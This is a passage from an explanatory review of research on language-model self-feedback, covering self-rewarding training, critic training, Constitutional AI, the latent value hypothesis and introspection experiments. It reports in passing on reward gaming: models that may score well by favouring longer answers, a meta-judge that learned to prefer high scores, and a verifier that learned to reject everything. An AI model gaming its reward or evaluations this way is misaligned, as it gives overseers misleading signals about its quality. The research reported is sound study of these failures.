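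The judging examples raised the share of pairs in the right order by 13.6 points, and the two later rounds added only 3.0 together. The test contained roughly 500 pairs, which gives each percentage a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the later gains may be partly noise. But the correlation rose by only 0.020 with the judging examples and by 0.071 with the later rounds, so how much general training appears to have helped depends on the measure. The two measures probably treat ties differently, because without ties, 78.7% of pairs in the right order would mean a correlation of about 0.57, more than twice the reported figure.

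The model's answers also more than doubled in length over the two rounds. If people tended to rank longer answers higher, a model that had learned to favour length would agree with them more often without judging any better. The new requests imitated Open Assistant, the source of the test rankings, so the model may have learned what a good answer looks like in that collection. The model did not improve at every task. From the first model to the last, its score on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, and its score on a test of factual questions fell from 35.5% to 31.9%.

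The choice of judging prompt mattered more than any of the training. Yuan and colleagues also tried a prompt that describes five levels of quality and asks the model to pick one. With this prompt, the model trained only on instruction data ranked 26.6% of pairs in the same order as humans, and the correlation was slightly negative. With the additive prompt, the same model ranked 65.1% of pairs correctly. Because the wording has such a large effect, a gain of one or two points could mean only that the model had become better at using a particular prompt. The judging examples also used the additive prompt, so this may explain some of their large effect too.

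Yuan and colleagues ran something close to the missing test when they trained a second series of models without any judging examples. The answers in this series also improved from round to round. But these models often ignored the scoring format, and when they followed it they tended to give every answer a 4. The first model yielded only 541 usable pairs and the second 429. Scoring evidently did not improve along with the answers, although pairs are also harder to find when answers become more alike. Yuan and colleagues report how well the later models in this series answered, but not how well they judged, which would test their hypothesis.

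They also ran only three iterations, including the initial training, with one model in one setting, and call their results preliminary.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

A better test would start from a base model, teach it to answer requests without any examples of judging, and then train four copies on equal numbers of preference pairs:

- pairs that the model chose with its own scores, as in the self-rewarding method
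- pairs that people chose
- pairs that people chose from answers of equal length
- the pairs that people chose, but with the winner picked at random

The training data should contain no requests for an evaluation. The researchers would need to measure instruction following without a model as judge, for instance by using a program to check word limits and other constraints. They would then test judging with several prompts, on answers from sources unrelated to the training data. They would also repeat the training a few times to see how much the results vary by chance.

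If getting better at following instructions in general makes a model a better judge, its judging should improve in the first three copies, roughly in line with its instruction following, and should not improve in the fourth. If length is the cause instead, the gain should disappear in the third copy. If judging improves only on Open Assistant, the model has learned the preferences particular to that collection.

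### Does judging stand still without direct training?

Later papers took nearly the opposite view. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) says a fundamental limitation of self-rewarding training is that the model gets better at answering while its ability to judge "remains static". The paper states this in its introduction without measuring it, and the claim conflicts with the small gains in judging that Yuan and colleagues reported. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) claims, more cautiously, that the self-rewarding method doesn't train the model to judge, and that this may be why the method's gains run out.

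The meta-rewarding method gives the model a third job. It answers a request and judges its answers as before, and then it acts as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own judgements of the same answer and picking the more accurate one. The winning and losing judgements become preference pairs for DPO, alongside the usual pairs of answers. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave it the same kind of judging examples as Yuan and colleagues, and ran ordinary self-rewarding training for comparison. Agreement with human rankings went like this:

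| | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 61.5% | 63.0% |

In the right-hand column, only rounds 1 and 2 trained judgements. The test was about as small as Yuan and colleagues', so differences of two or three points mean little. Still, the left-hand column shows no sign that judging improves as a side effect. The model's answers improved throughout, but its agreement with people ended slightly lower than it began.

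Direct training did not do much better, and the gain from round 2 had disappeared by round 4. One reason is that the judge was trained on the preferences of a meta-judge that favoured high scores. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher one 63% of the time at first, and 98% of the time after one round of training. The judge's average score then rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell answers apart.

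A second test casts doubt on the claim that the ability to judge stays static. Each model picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 then compared the two. The model trained only on answers agreed with GPT-4 61.7% of the time at the start, 55.2% after round 1 and 64.4% after round 4. The final score was almost the same as that of the model that had also trained on judgements (64.5%). Most of the rise after round 1 was a recovery from the earlier drop, so the scores don't show a steady improvement.

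The judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points in Llama 2 70B but by only 0.4 points in Llama 3 8B. This may be because Llama 3 had already had extensive instruction tuning, which may have included judging. But the researchers also trained Llama 3 at a learning rate about a hundred times lower than Llama 2, so the examples may have changed the model very little.

Garg and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They asked each model whether an answer was suitable, rather than asking for a score, and measured the probability that it would reply "Yes". On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, the instruction-tuned versions consistently judged better than the base models. Models tuned specifically for mathematics judged worse than general ones, and Garg and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to write long chains of reasoning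 even when asked for one word. Both results fit the view that instruction tuning helps a model judge, though developers may well include examples of judging in their instruction tuning.

The way of asking again made a large difference. With the five-point prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct preferred the right answer in 17% of pairs, often because it gave both answers the same score. Scoring answers by the probability the model assigned to "Yes" raised this to 78%, so the model had a usable preference that its written scores did not show. By this measure, however, a Llama model with one billion parameters scored 88% on the mathematics pairs and one with eight billion scored 55%, so those pairs probably test something besides mathematical judgement.

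### How well models judge instruction following

If judging is a by-product of following instructions, models should be especially good at judging whether an answer followed its instructions. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IF-RewardBench* with 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. Each instruction has a checklist of about five constraints. Human annotators, or a program where one was available, decided which constraints each answer met. One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more.

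The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a Kendall correlation of 0.609 when it checked the constraints one at a time, compared with 0.755 for people. Ignoring ties, these correlations would mean that Gemini put about 80% of pairs in the right order and people about 88%. The open models GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored around 0.4, and the small Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.094.

Models were much worse at spotting violated constraints than at confirming met ones. Wen and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines how many cases a judge finds with how often it is right when it reports one. The answers met about three quarters of the constraints, so a judge that approved everything would score roughly 0.85 on met constraints and zero on violated ones. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.840 and 0.251, not far from the scores of such a judge. Gemini 3 Pro did considerably better, with 0.909 and 0.681. The score on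 violated constraints matters more for self-feedback because a critic's purpose is to find errors.

Training a model specifically to judge didn't guarantee success either. When judges had to compare whole answers without a checklist, every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2, while the general model Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513. Wen and colleagues conclude that the reward models generalise poorly. That is probably true, but the comparison is also between older, smaller models and a much stronger one. LMUnit, a reward model built on Qwen-2.5-72B, scored 0.081, higher than the 0.048 scored by the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen. Training as a judge may have helped a little, but far less than using a stronger general model.

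Judges also did worse on stronger models' answers, which are better and differ less from one another. As a model improves, its own drafts therefore become harder to judge, so its judging has to improve for its self-feedback to stay as reliable.

### Learning to predict critiques

Several recent methods directly train models to criticize answers. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an answer, receives a reward (often just 1 for right and 0 for wrong), and becomes more likely to produce answers that earn rewards. The reward doesn't identify what was wrong with a failed answer.

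*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds written critiques to training. Llama-3.1-8B answered a question, a much larger Qwen model with 235 billion parameters criticised the answer, and Llama tried again. In one of the paper's two methods, Llama also learned to predict the critique. For a question x, an answer y and a critique c, this method maximises the usual reward plus λ log p(c|x, y), where p is the probability Llama gives to the critique and λ sets how much weight predicting it gets.

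Song and colleagues argue that critiques help most when success is rare. If a fraction ε of a model's answers succeed, it needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to learn reliably from rewards alone. Before training, Llama solved 5.8% of "Knights and Knaves" puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying, or about one in 17. Critiques let it learn from the other 16 attempts as well.

Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's accuracy on these puzzles to 37.3%, and adding critique prediction raised it to 88.0%. On MATH500, a test of competition problems, accuracy rose from 37.6% before training to 52.6% with reinforcement learning alone and 56.7% with critique prediction added. The model wrote these first answers without any feedback, so learning to criticise had made it better at answering.

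Song and colleagues then let the trained models criticise and revise their own answers for up to five rounds. They tried rewarding Llama for self-critiques that led to correct revisions, but on mathematics its answers improved no more from round to round than they did without that reward. Adding critique prediction made revision improve the answers substantially more, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds. Apparently, rewarding good outcomes was not enough to teach useful criticism, and the model needed to see examples of it. But those examples came from a far larger model, so Llama may have learned some of that model's knowledge of the tasks as well as its way of criticising.

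### Training the generator and the verifier together

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, used neither a larger teacher nor correct answers. Their method has one model write solutions to mathematics problems and also verify them. For each problem:

1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the provisional right answer.
2. The model checks up to eight solutions that reach this answer. If it doesn't approve more than half of them, the problem is dropped from training.
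3. It also checks a solution that reached the least common answer, an equal number of times. It earns a reward for accepting the common answer and rejecting the rare one.
4. Whenever it marks a solution as wrong, it writes six revisions, and those that reach the common answer earn a reward.

The second step deals with a weakness of majority voting. A model trained on its own majority answers becomes more consistent, including in its mistakes, and voting can't catch a mistake the model makes nearly every time.

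Pan and colleagues compared this with TTRL, a training method that rewards only agreement with the majority answer. They also ran their own method without training the model to verify. The table shows MATH500 results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which revised an answer only if it had judged that answer wrong.

| Training | First answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 53.3% |
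| Answers only (TTRL) | 65.1% | 65.0% |
| CoVerRL without training to verify | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Full CoVerRL | 69.0% | 71.9% |

Training on answers alone raised first-answer accuracy by almost 12 points, from 53.5% to 65.1%, but self-correction still produced no visible gain. This is the best evidence here that a model doesn't learn to give itself useful feedback just by getting better at its task. It isn't quite conclusive, because the repair rate needed to break even also rose, from about 1.2 times the harm rate to about 1.9 times. The model's judging could have improved slightly without producing a visible gain.

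Direct training improved verification a lot. The small Qwen model's accuracy at judging its own MATH500 solutions rose from 55.8% to 81.2%, and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen's rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. Some of the improvement carried over to judging other models' solutions. On a mathematics section of RewardBench, a Llama model with three billion parameters went from 58.6% to 70.0%, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo at 67.3%. Learning to verify also seems to help a model generate answers, since the full method produced better first answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) likewise reports that training a model to check its own work improves how it generates answers.

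The trained verifier still missed about half of the errors that majority voting had let through. During training, the share of these errors that the small Qwen model caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it wrongly rejected around 5% of correct majority answers.

The training can also fail easily. Pan and colleagues tried PAG, an existing reinforcement learning method for self-correction, with majority answers in place of correct ones. The model learned to reject every solution, right or wrong, and its accuracy collapsed. Balancing the accepted and rejected examples helped prevent this. In another test, they trained the model on verification but not on revision. Self-correction then lowered accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 31.0% to 25.4%, which suggests that knowing when to revise doesn't help much if the model revises badly.

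### Critics fitted to one writer

Majority voting doesn't work for an essay or a story, because no two drafts are the same. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied critiques of this kind of writing, first varying the size of the critic while keeping the writer the same. Larger critics wrote better critiques, according to a judge that saw only the request, the draft and the critique. But on average, the writer hardly followed these critiques more closely or improved its drafts more. A larger writer, given the same critiques, followed them more closely and improved its drafts more.

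Kim and colleagues concluded that a critic should learn what a particular writer can use. They used one copy of Qwen3-8B as the writer and another as the critic. The critic wrote four critiques of each draft, and the writer made a separate revision from each critique. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, then scored each sequence of draft, critique and revision from 1 to 10. A critique scored well if it found a real weakness, the writer acted on it, and that aspect of the text improved. Reinforcement learning then made the critic more likely to write high-scoring critiques.

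The trained critic was tested by having the untrained writer revise the same drafts with different feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality.

| Feedback given to the writer | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None, just a request to revise | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| A critique by the untrained 120-billion-parameter model | +1.49 |
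| The trained critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

About a third of the best gain came without any critique. The rest required a critique of the right draft, so the trained critic was not only supplying a helpful tone or format. An untrained model 15 times larger was only about half as useful as the trained critic.

Kim and colleagues next used the revisions to train the writer with DPO, so that it would write better first drafts. A critic fitted to this writer raised the writer's score by 3.63 points, while critics fitted to smaller Qwen and Llama models raised it by 2.75 and 2.29. So most of what a critic learned was useful to other writers too, and fitting the critic to this particular writer added about a point. Retraining the critic as the writer changed, over three rounds, lifted the final score from 75.96 to 76.72. These differences are small, but on 50 writing prompts people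 also preferred the writer trained with the fitted critic to the one trained with the larger model's critiques, by 35 to 7, and retraining the critic won by 36 to 5.

The larger model was a mediocre critic for this writer, but its judgments could train a better critic. As a judge, it had the advantage of seeing what the writer did with each critique.

### Critique as a by-product

Training models directly to critique raised verification accuracy from near chance to above 80%, and it made an 8-billion-parameter critic more useful than a 120-billion-parameter one. These gains suggest that critique is more than a by-product of following instructions, since direct training would otherwise add little to a model that already follows them well. General training may improve judging a little, as Yuan and colleagues believe, but nobody has yet shown that it does so reliably.

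The elicitation version of the claim, in which the ability comes from pretraining and later training only makes it available, is better supported. Some of these methods add very little new information to the model. The evaluations used to train Llama 2 to judge were written by another model in the same family, and human rankings were used only to filter them. CoVerRL's training signal came entirely from the model's own answers and votes. In both cases, ordinary instruction tuning had left much of the model's ability to judge unused. The model could already produce good judgements some of the time, and the further training made them more frequent.

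The critics that learned from larger models, however, could have learned new standards for what counts as a fault. Song and colleagues' Llama was trained to imitate the critiques of a model about thirty times its size, and Kim and colleagues' critic was trained to write critiques that a model fifteen times its size would approve.

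## Knowledge the model has but does not use in its first answer

Someone who types "definately" in a hurry will often spot the mistake when asked to proofread, because they already know the correct spelling. Self-feedback may work in a similar way. On this view, the model learned most of what it needs to criticise its draft during pretraining but didn't use all of that knowledge when writing the draft. Asking for feedback leads it to use what it left out.

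A model may write a critique when asked because it has learned to follow instructions, and the critique may sometimes be right because the model already has the relevant knowledge. If so, the model should show signs of this knowledge before anyone trains it to criticise, and no request should help where the knowledge is missing.

### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues started with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it how its response was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it replied that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When they asked it to rewrite the answer without harmful content, it advised against the hacking and gave those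 reasons.

No prompt in this exchange stated that hacking invades people's privacy. The pretraining data probably included this fact many times, but the model did not use it in its first answer.

Bai and colleagues had a model critique and revise its answer to each of about 183,000 prompts over four rounds. Each round used one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. These principles made up the "constitution", along with some worked examples, which were included because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse. The researchers then trained a pretrained model on the revisions so that it would give similar answers on the first try. A separate model trained on human preferences rated the answers more harmless after every round, though also less helpful.

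The critiques seem to have mattered less than the request for a less harmful answer. When Bai and colleagues made that request without a critique, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. Their 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts. This fits better with the idea that the model already has the knowledge and only needs a prompt that raises the subject than with the idea that the critique supplies that knowledge.

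Their second phase is more informative about pretraining. In this phase, a judge had to pick the less harmful of two answers. For the main version, the researchers used a model with no training beyond pretraining as the judge, and prompted it with a principle and a few examples. Reinforcement learning on its choices produced an assistant that human raters found less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, so pretraining was apparently enough for choosing the better answer. When the researchers wanted the judge to reason in writing before choosing, they switched to the instruction-following model, which had further training and wrote better reasoning.

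### The latent value hypothesis

Learning from a model's own judgements in this way is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, asks why it works when a model that can recognise harm could presumably have avoided producing it. The same puzzle applies to self-feedback.

Young's answer, the latent value hypothesis, is that pretraining encodes human values as directions in the model's internal representations. A representation is a long list of numbers that the model computes from a text, so we can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space can correspond to a property such as harmlessness, so that more harmless texts lie further along it.

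Write h for the representation of an answer y to a prompt x. Young makes three assumptions:

- The true safety of the answer is h·v\* plus random noise, where v\* is the safety direction.
- The log-probability that the base model writes the answer is h·w plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where w is the generation direction.
- Under a constitution c, the model prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(h₁·v_c − h₂·v_c), where v_c is the direction that the constitution activates.

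Training on these preferences with DPO changes the generation direction from w to w + λv_c, where λ = 1/β is larger when training lets the model move further from its starting point. For small λ, average safety changes by about λ(Σv_c)·v\*, where Σ describes how the representations vary across the model's answers. If the representations vary equally in every direction, training improves safety exactly when v_c and v\* are less than a right angle apart (v_c·v\* > 0).

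Young then argues that the constitution's direction, v_c, will usually be closer to v\* than the generation direction, w, is. Pretraining trains a model to predict all kinds of text, and only a small share of it concerns values, so w points only slightly towards safety. A constitution, by contrast, mentions harm explicitly.

In Young's two-dimensional example, the safety direction is (1, 0) and the generation direction is (0.1, 0.995). Only a tenth of the generation direction points towards safety, so the model hardly distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones. Setting λ to 1, training adds the constitution's direction to the generation direction, and the last two columns rescale the sum to length 1:

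| Constitution | Direction it activates | Sum | New generation direction | Part towards safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well chosen | (0.95, 0.31) | (1.05, 1.305) | (0.63, 0.78) | 0.63 |
| Adversarial | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.7, 1.595) | (−0.40, 0.92) | −0.40 |

The well-chosen constitution makes the model favour safe answers, and the adversarial one makes it favour harmful ones.

According to the paper's abstract, RLAIF helps when the constitution's direction matches true values better than the generation direction does. The theorem has a weaker condition, requiring only that v_c·v\* be positive. In this example, a model that judged with its own generation direction would also become slightly safer, because training would make the answers it already favours more likely (sharpening). So an improvement after training on self-judgements doesn't prove that the model judged with knowledge it hadn't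 used when writing. The size of the improvement is better evidence, and in this example the constitution's direction gives 9.5 times the initial gain that the generation direction does.

### The objection that no new information enters

A model that criticises itself consults no outside source, so it may seem impossible for it to end up with a better answer. A theorem called the data processing inequality appears to support this. If Z is computed only from Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does:

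I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't say that a revision can be no better than the draft. Let K be the facts that matter for a task and θ the trained model. For a fixed prompt, the inequality gives two limits:

I(K; draft) ≤ I(K; θ) and I(K; revision) ≤ I(K; θ).

A revision is not limited to the information in the draft, because the model also has the original task and everything it learned in training.

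Processing cannot add information, but it can make information usable. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97. Anyone who has the number therefore already has the factors in the theorem's sense, though most people would need a while to work them out.

In Constitutional AI, the model gets some new information from the principles, which people wrote to specify the standard it should apply. A model trained on internet text has seen people both admire and condemn a clever hack, and a single sentence can specify which view to use.

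The inequality does set a limit, because a critique cannot supply a fact that is in neither the model nor the prompt. Young derives a similar limit for values. Let ρ be the correlation between an answer's true safety and the best estimate of it that the model's representations allow. When a judge chooses between two answers, perfect judgement gives an average safety gain of 0.56 standard deviations over a random choice. The best possible constitution gives ρ times that gain, or 0.45 if ρ is 0.8.

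*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then gave them maths problems together with wrong solutions they had written earlier. The training had not led the models to correct themselves and had done little to improve their reasoning in Korean. The knowledge view predicts this result because the models had little knowledge for training to bring out, although reinforcement learning can fail for many other reasons.

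### What the hypothesis assumes

Young assumes that a prompt can activate the right direction and says the mechanism is beyond the paper's scope. This is a large omission, because almost all of the improvement in the two-dimensional example comes from assuming that the constitution's direction has a safety component of 0.95. A base model could represent harm well and still not compare two answers by their harmfulness when asked. To explain this step, the latent value hypothesis therefore needs some account of how models follow instructions.

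The step can also go wrong. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, changing the judging prompt sharply lowered a model's agreement with people, although its stored knowledge stayed the same. Young acknowledges that the theory can't predict which direction a given wording will activate, and warns that instructing a model in its constitution to be authentic or not preachy might unintentionally make it less safe.

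Young argues that the theory fits earlier findings, some of which support it better than others, but does not test it with new experiments. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls whether chat models refuse requests, and it exists even before safety training. This is good evidence that pretraining creates at least one relevant direction. Young also cites Harrison Lee and colleagues, who found that RLAIF works better when a larger model does the judging. Young attributes this to larger models representing values more accurately, but larger models also follow instructions better, so the finding supports both explanations.

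The theory works for qualities where more is always better, such as honesty, but Young shows that it breaks down for qualities that have a right amount, such as formality or detail. Many ordinary critiques, such as "this is too long", are about the second kind. The theory is also about training on judgements, so it does not cover a loop of critique and revision, where only the prompt changes.

### Reflection in base models

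The most direct way to test whether the ability comes from pretraining is to look for it in models that have had no other training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-2, an open family of models, saved at different points in pretraining. Each snapshot received a problem and a wrong chain of reasoning, usually followed by the word "Wait,", and continued from there. In one set of tests, another model had inserted the errors, while the other set used the snapshot's own failed attempts.

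Some of the continuations closely resemble self-criticism. For example, a seven-billion-parameter model from early in pretraining continued with "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and corrected its total to 8.

Across six sets of problems, snapshots overcame inserted errors in 231 of the 240 combinations of problem set and snapshot, and their own errors in 154. These figures are less impressive than they look because one correct answer was enough for a combination to count, and the sets of inserted errors contained up to 9,070 problems. Essential AI also counted every correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned a mistake, so some of these successes could be lucky second attempts.

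The trends are more convincing. With more pretraining, the snapshots more often explicitly pointed out errors in their own reasoning. The correlation between how often they did this and the logarithm of computation ranged from 0.49 to 0.88 across the six sets. For correcting those errors, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.69, so the snapshots seem to have improved more steadily at noticing errors than at correcting them.

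An experiment with the prompt suggests what held the models back. On one set of maths problems with inserted errors, the researchers compared no added words, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," closely followed the formula

a = e·b + (1 − e)·n.

Here e is how often the model explicitly acknowledged an error after "Wait,", b is its accuracy after the full admission, and n is its accuracy with no added words when it didn't mention an error. The model did about as well after recognising the mistake by itself as it did after being told about it, so much of the difficulty lay in recognising the mistake.

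But every chain of reasoning in these tests was wrong, so a model that always admitted a mistake would have appeared to perform very well. The tests show that a base model can sometimes repair an error, but they don't measure how often it would change a correct answer to a wrong one.

*From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that pretrained models spontaneously reflected on their own reasoning in only about 0.6% of cases when solving MATH500 problems, and did so much more often after reinforcement learning. The pretrained models' internal representations still distinguished reflective passages from others. This is close to what the elicitation claim predicts, since the behaviour exists after pretraining and later training makes it common.

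### Recovering from inserted errors

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, looked for the same ability at a later stage of training. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted an error (changing 1.5 to 15, for example), and the first model continued as if it had written the whole text. No one asked it to check anything. Accuracy was as follows:

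| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error inserted | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

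QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length before answering. The others are ordinary chat models, but the larger two still recovered fairly often. In one solution, Llama used an overtime rate of 1.5 and then wrote that the problem had given 1.2. Silver and colleagues conclude that reasoning training amplifies an ability that models already have. Their results show that the ability precedes reasoning training, but not whether it also precedes instruction tuning, because they tested the models as chat assistants.

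The ability is also fragile. QwQ's accuracy fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when a different model had written the start of the GSM8K solution, apparently because the unfamiliar style did not trigger its usual checking. R1's accuracy barely changed.

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model found the error. In a similar experiment in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models corrected the inserted error in 27% of continuations, carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%, and reached the right answer without correcting it in the other 45%. If the same holds for Silver and colleagues' models, their recovery rates overstate how often they correct errors.

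Inserted errors may also be easier for a model to catch than its own, since it probably would not have written them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) nevertheless concludes that models have a latent ability to correct their own errors.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A model can also recognise that a draft is flawed without describing the flaw in its critique. Saunders and colleagues proposed measuring three abilities on the same task: generating answers, discriminating between flawed and sound ones, and critiquing them. A model has this problem if it discriminates better than it critiques. If it discriminates better than it generates, it is writing answers that it could recognise as flawed.

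These comparisons would mean little if a different model did each task, because one model might have more knowledge than another. Saunders and colleagues therefore trained each model on all the tasks together, reasoning that any knowledge of an error it had when answering would also be available when criticising. Besides summaries, they used artificial tasks with exact answers. In one, the model added two six-digit numbers, and a correct critique had to identify a wrong digit and give its correct value.

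The paper attributed the lasting gap between discriminating and critiquing to unexpressed knowledge, but there is another possible explanation. A model can learn that a certain kind of summary usually has flaws, and so answer "yes" when asked whether one does, without knowing of any particular flaw to put in a critique.

Their results on revision fit the idea of unexpressed knowledge somewhat better. Large models improved their summaries more when revising with good critiques selected from several samples than when revising without a critique. The models could evidently write useful critiques, but not reliably on the first attempt. Small models did not improve at all. All the models had trained on critiques written by people, so the experiment can't show how much of the ability came from pretraining.

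### A critique mechanism inside reasoning models

A more direct approach is to look for unspoken error detection in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models, which write out their thinking before giving a separate final answer. In one case, the thinking ended with an answer of $20 because of the inserted error, but the model then gave the correct final answer of $18.

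On GSM8K problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave a correct final answer after an incorrect conclusion in 55% to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. By contrast, Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its visible reasoning 43% of the time, and gave a correct final answer without visibly correcting the error 20% of the time.

Phan and colleagues then looked for this silent recovery in the activations. For 1,000 problems, they compared the activations for final answers that followed corrupted reasoning with those for final answers that followed correct reasoning, using only cases where both answers were right. They call the average difference a critique vector. Adding it to the activations made the models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. The vector also raised the probability of words such as "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait".

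The steering results suggest that the vector affects error detection rather than just correlating with it. But part of the vector may represent contradiction in general, because it was found by comparing cases where the final answer contradicts the preceding reasoning with cases where it does not.

A simpler explanation for the silent recoveries is that the models may have ignored the bad reasoning and solved the problem again, which would not be hard on GSM8K. But the pattern persisted when Phan and colleagues hid the original question, leaving only the corrupted reasoning, and also on new problems that could not have been in the training data. These checks make memorisation unlikely, but a model could still redo the calculation from numbers in the reasoning.

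How the models handled their own mistakes matters most for self-feedback. Without inserted errors, the models reached a wrong conclusion and then gave the right answer in at most 1.9% of problems. That figure exaggerates the contrast with inserted errors, because the models' reasoning was seldom wrong. On the GSM8K problems where the reasoning did reach a wrong conclusion, the final answer was still right 5% to 11% of the time, far below the rates for inserted errors. Natural mistakes occur on problems the model finds hard, where it may lack the knowledge that would expose the mistake.

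### Knowledge about the subject and introspection

When a model checks its own answer of "3 + 4 = 6", it needs to know that 3 + 4 is 7 to find the error. It doesn't need to know how the error came about, for example that it guessed. Knowing that would take introspection, or access to its own internal states.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four conditions for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, must depend causally on that state, must not be something the model could infer from its own earlier output, and must draw on an internal representation of that state. Ordinary self-feedback fails the third condition because the model reads its own draft. This doesn't make the feedback less useful, since a critique based only on the text can be completely correct.

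In experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, added the activation pattern for a concept, such as "bread", to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-feedback. When Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Claude's own reply, Claude later disowned it as an accident. If Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude was apparently using some trace of its earlier state as well as the text. Such a trace might help a model judge whether it meant to write something, but not whether what it wrote was true.

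Later studies reproduced the detection of injected concepts but disagree about what it means. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layers, Qwen reported 54% of injections and Llama 32%, and neither reported one when there was none. Both were much worse at naming the concept, and three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

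Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this counts as introspection at all. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without editing its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models react to anything odd, whether it comes from the text or from their own activations. They also found that models could solve some earlier tests of introspection from the input alone.

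Evidence from outside the injection experiments is also divided. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model with introspection should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on records of that behaviour, and in their experiments it did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed and describes an opposite result from Siyuan Song and colleagues, who found that a model's statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

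Comparing models at different stages of training suggests that self-feedback doesn't require this kind of introspection. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1 still could not tell the difference after ordinary instruction tuning, and gained that ability only after DPO. Yet Essential AI found that the base versions of OLMo-2 could already correct some of their own mistakes. The models and tests differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but base models' self-correction would be hard to explain if a model had to detect its own internal states to correct an error.

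Introspection could still improve self-feedback. In Agolli's imagined case, a critic overruled many well-founded conclusions because it couldn't access the signal that supported them. A model that could tell which parts of its draft it had guessed could look for errors there and leave the rest alone, which might lower its harm rate. The injection experiments do not test this ability, because noticing an injected concept is different from telling a guess from a memory.

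## When checking an answer is easier than producing one

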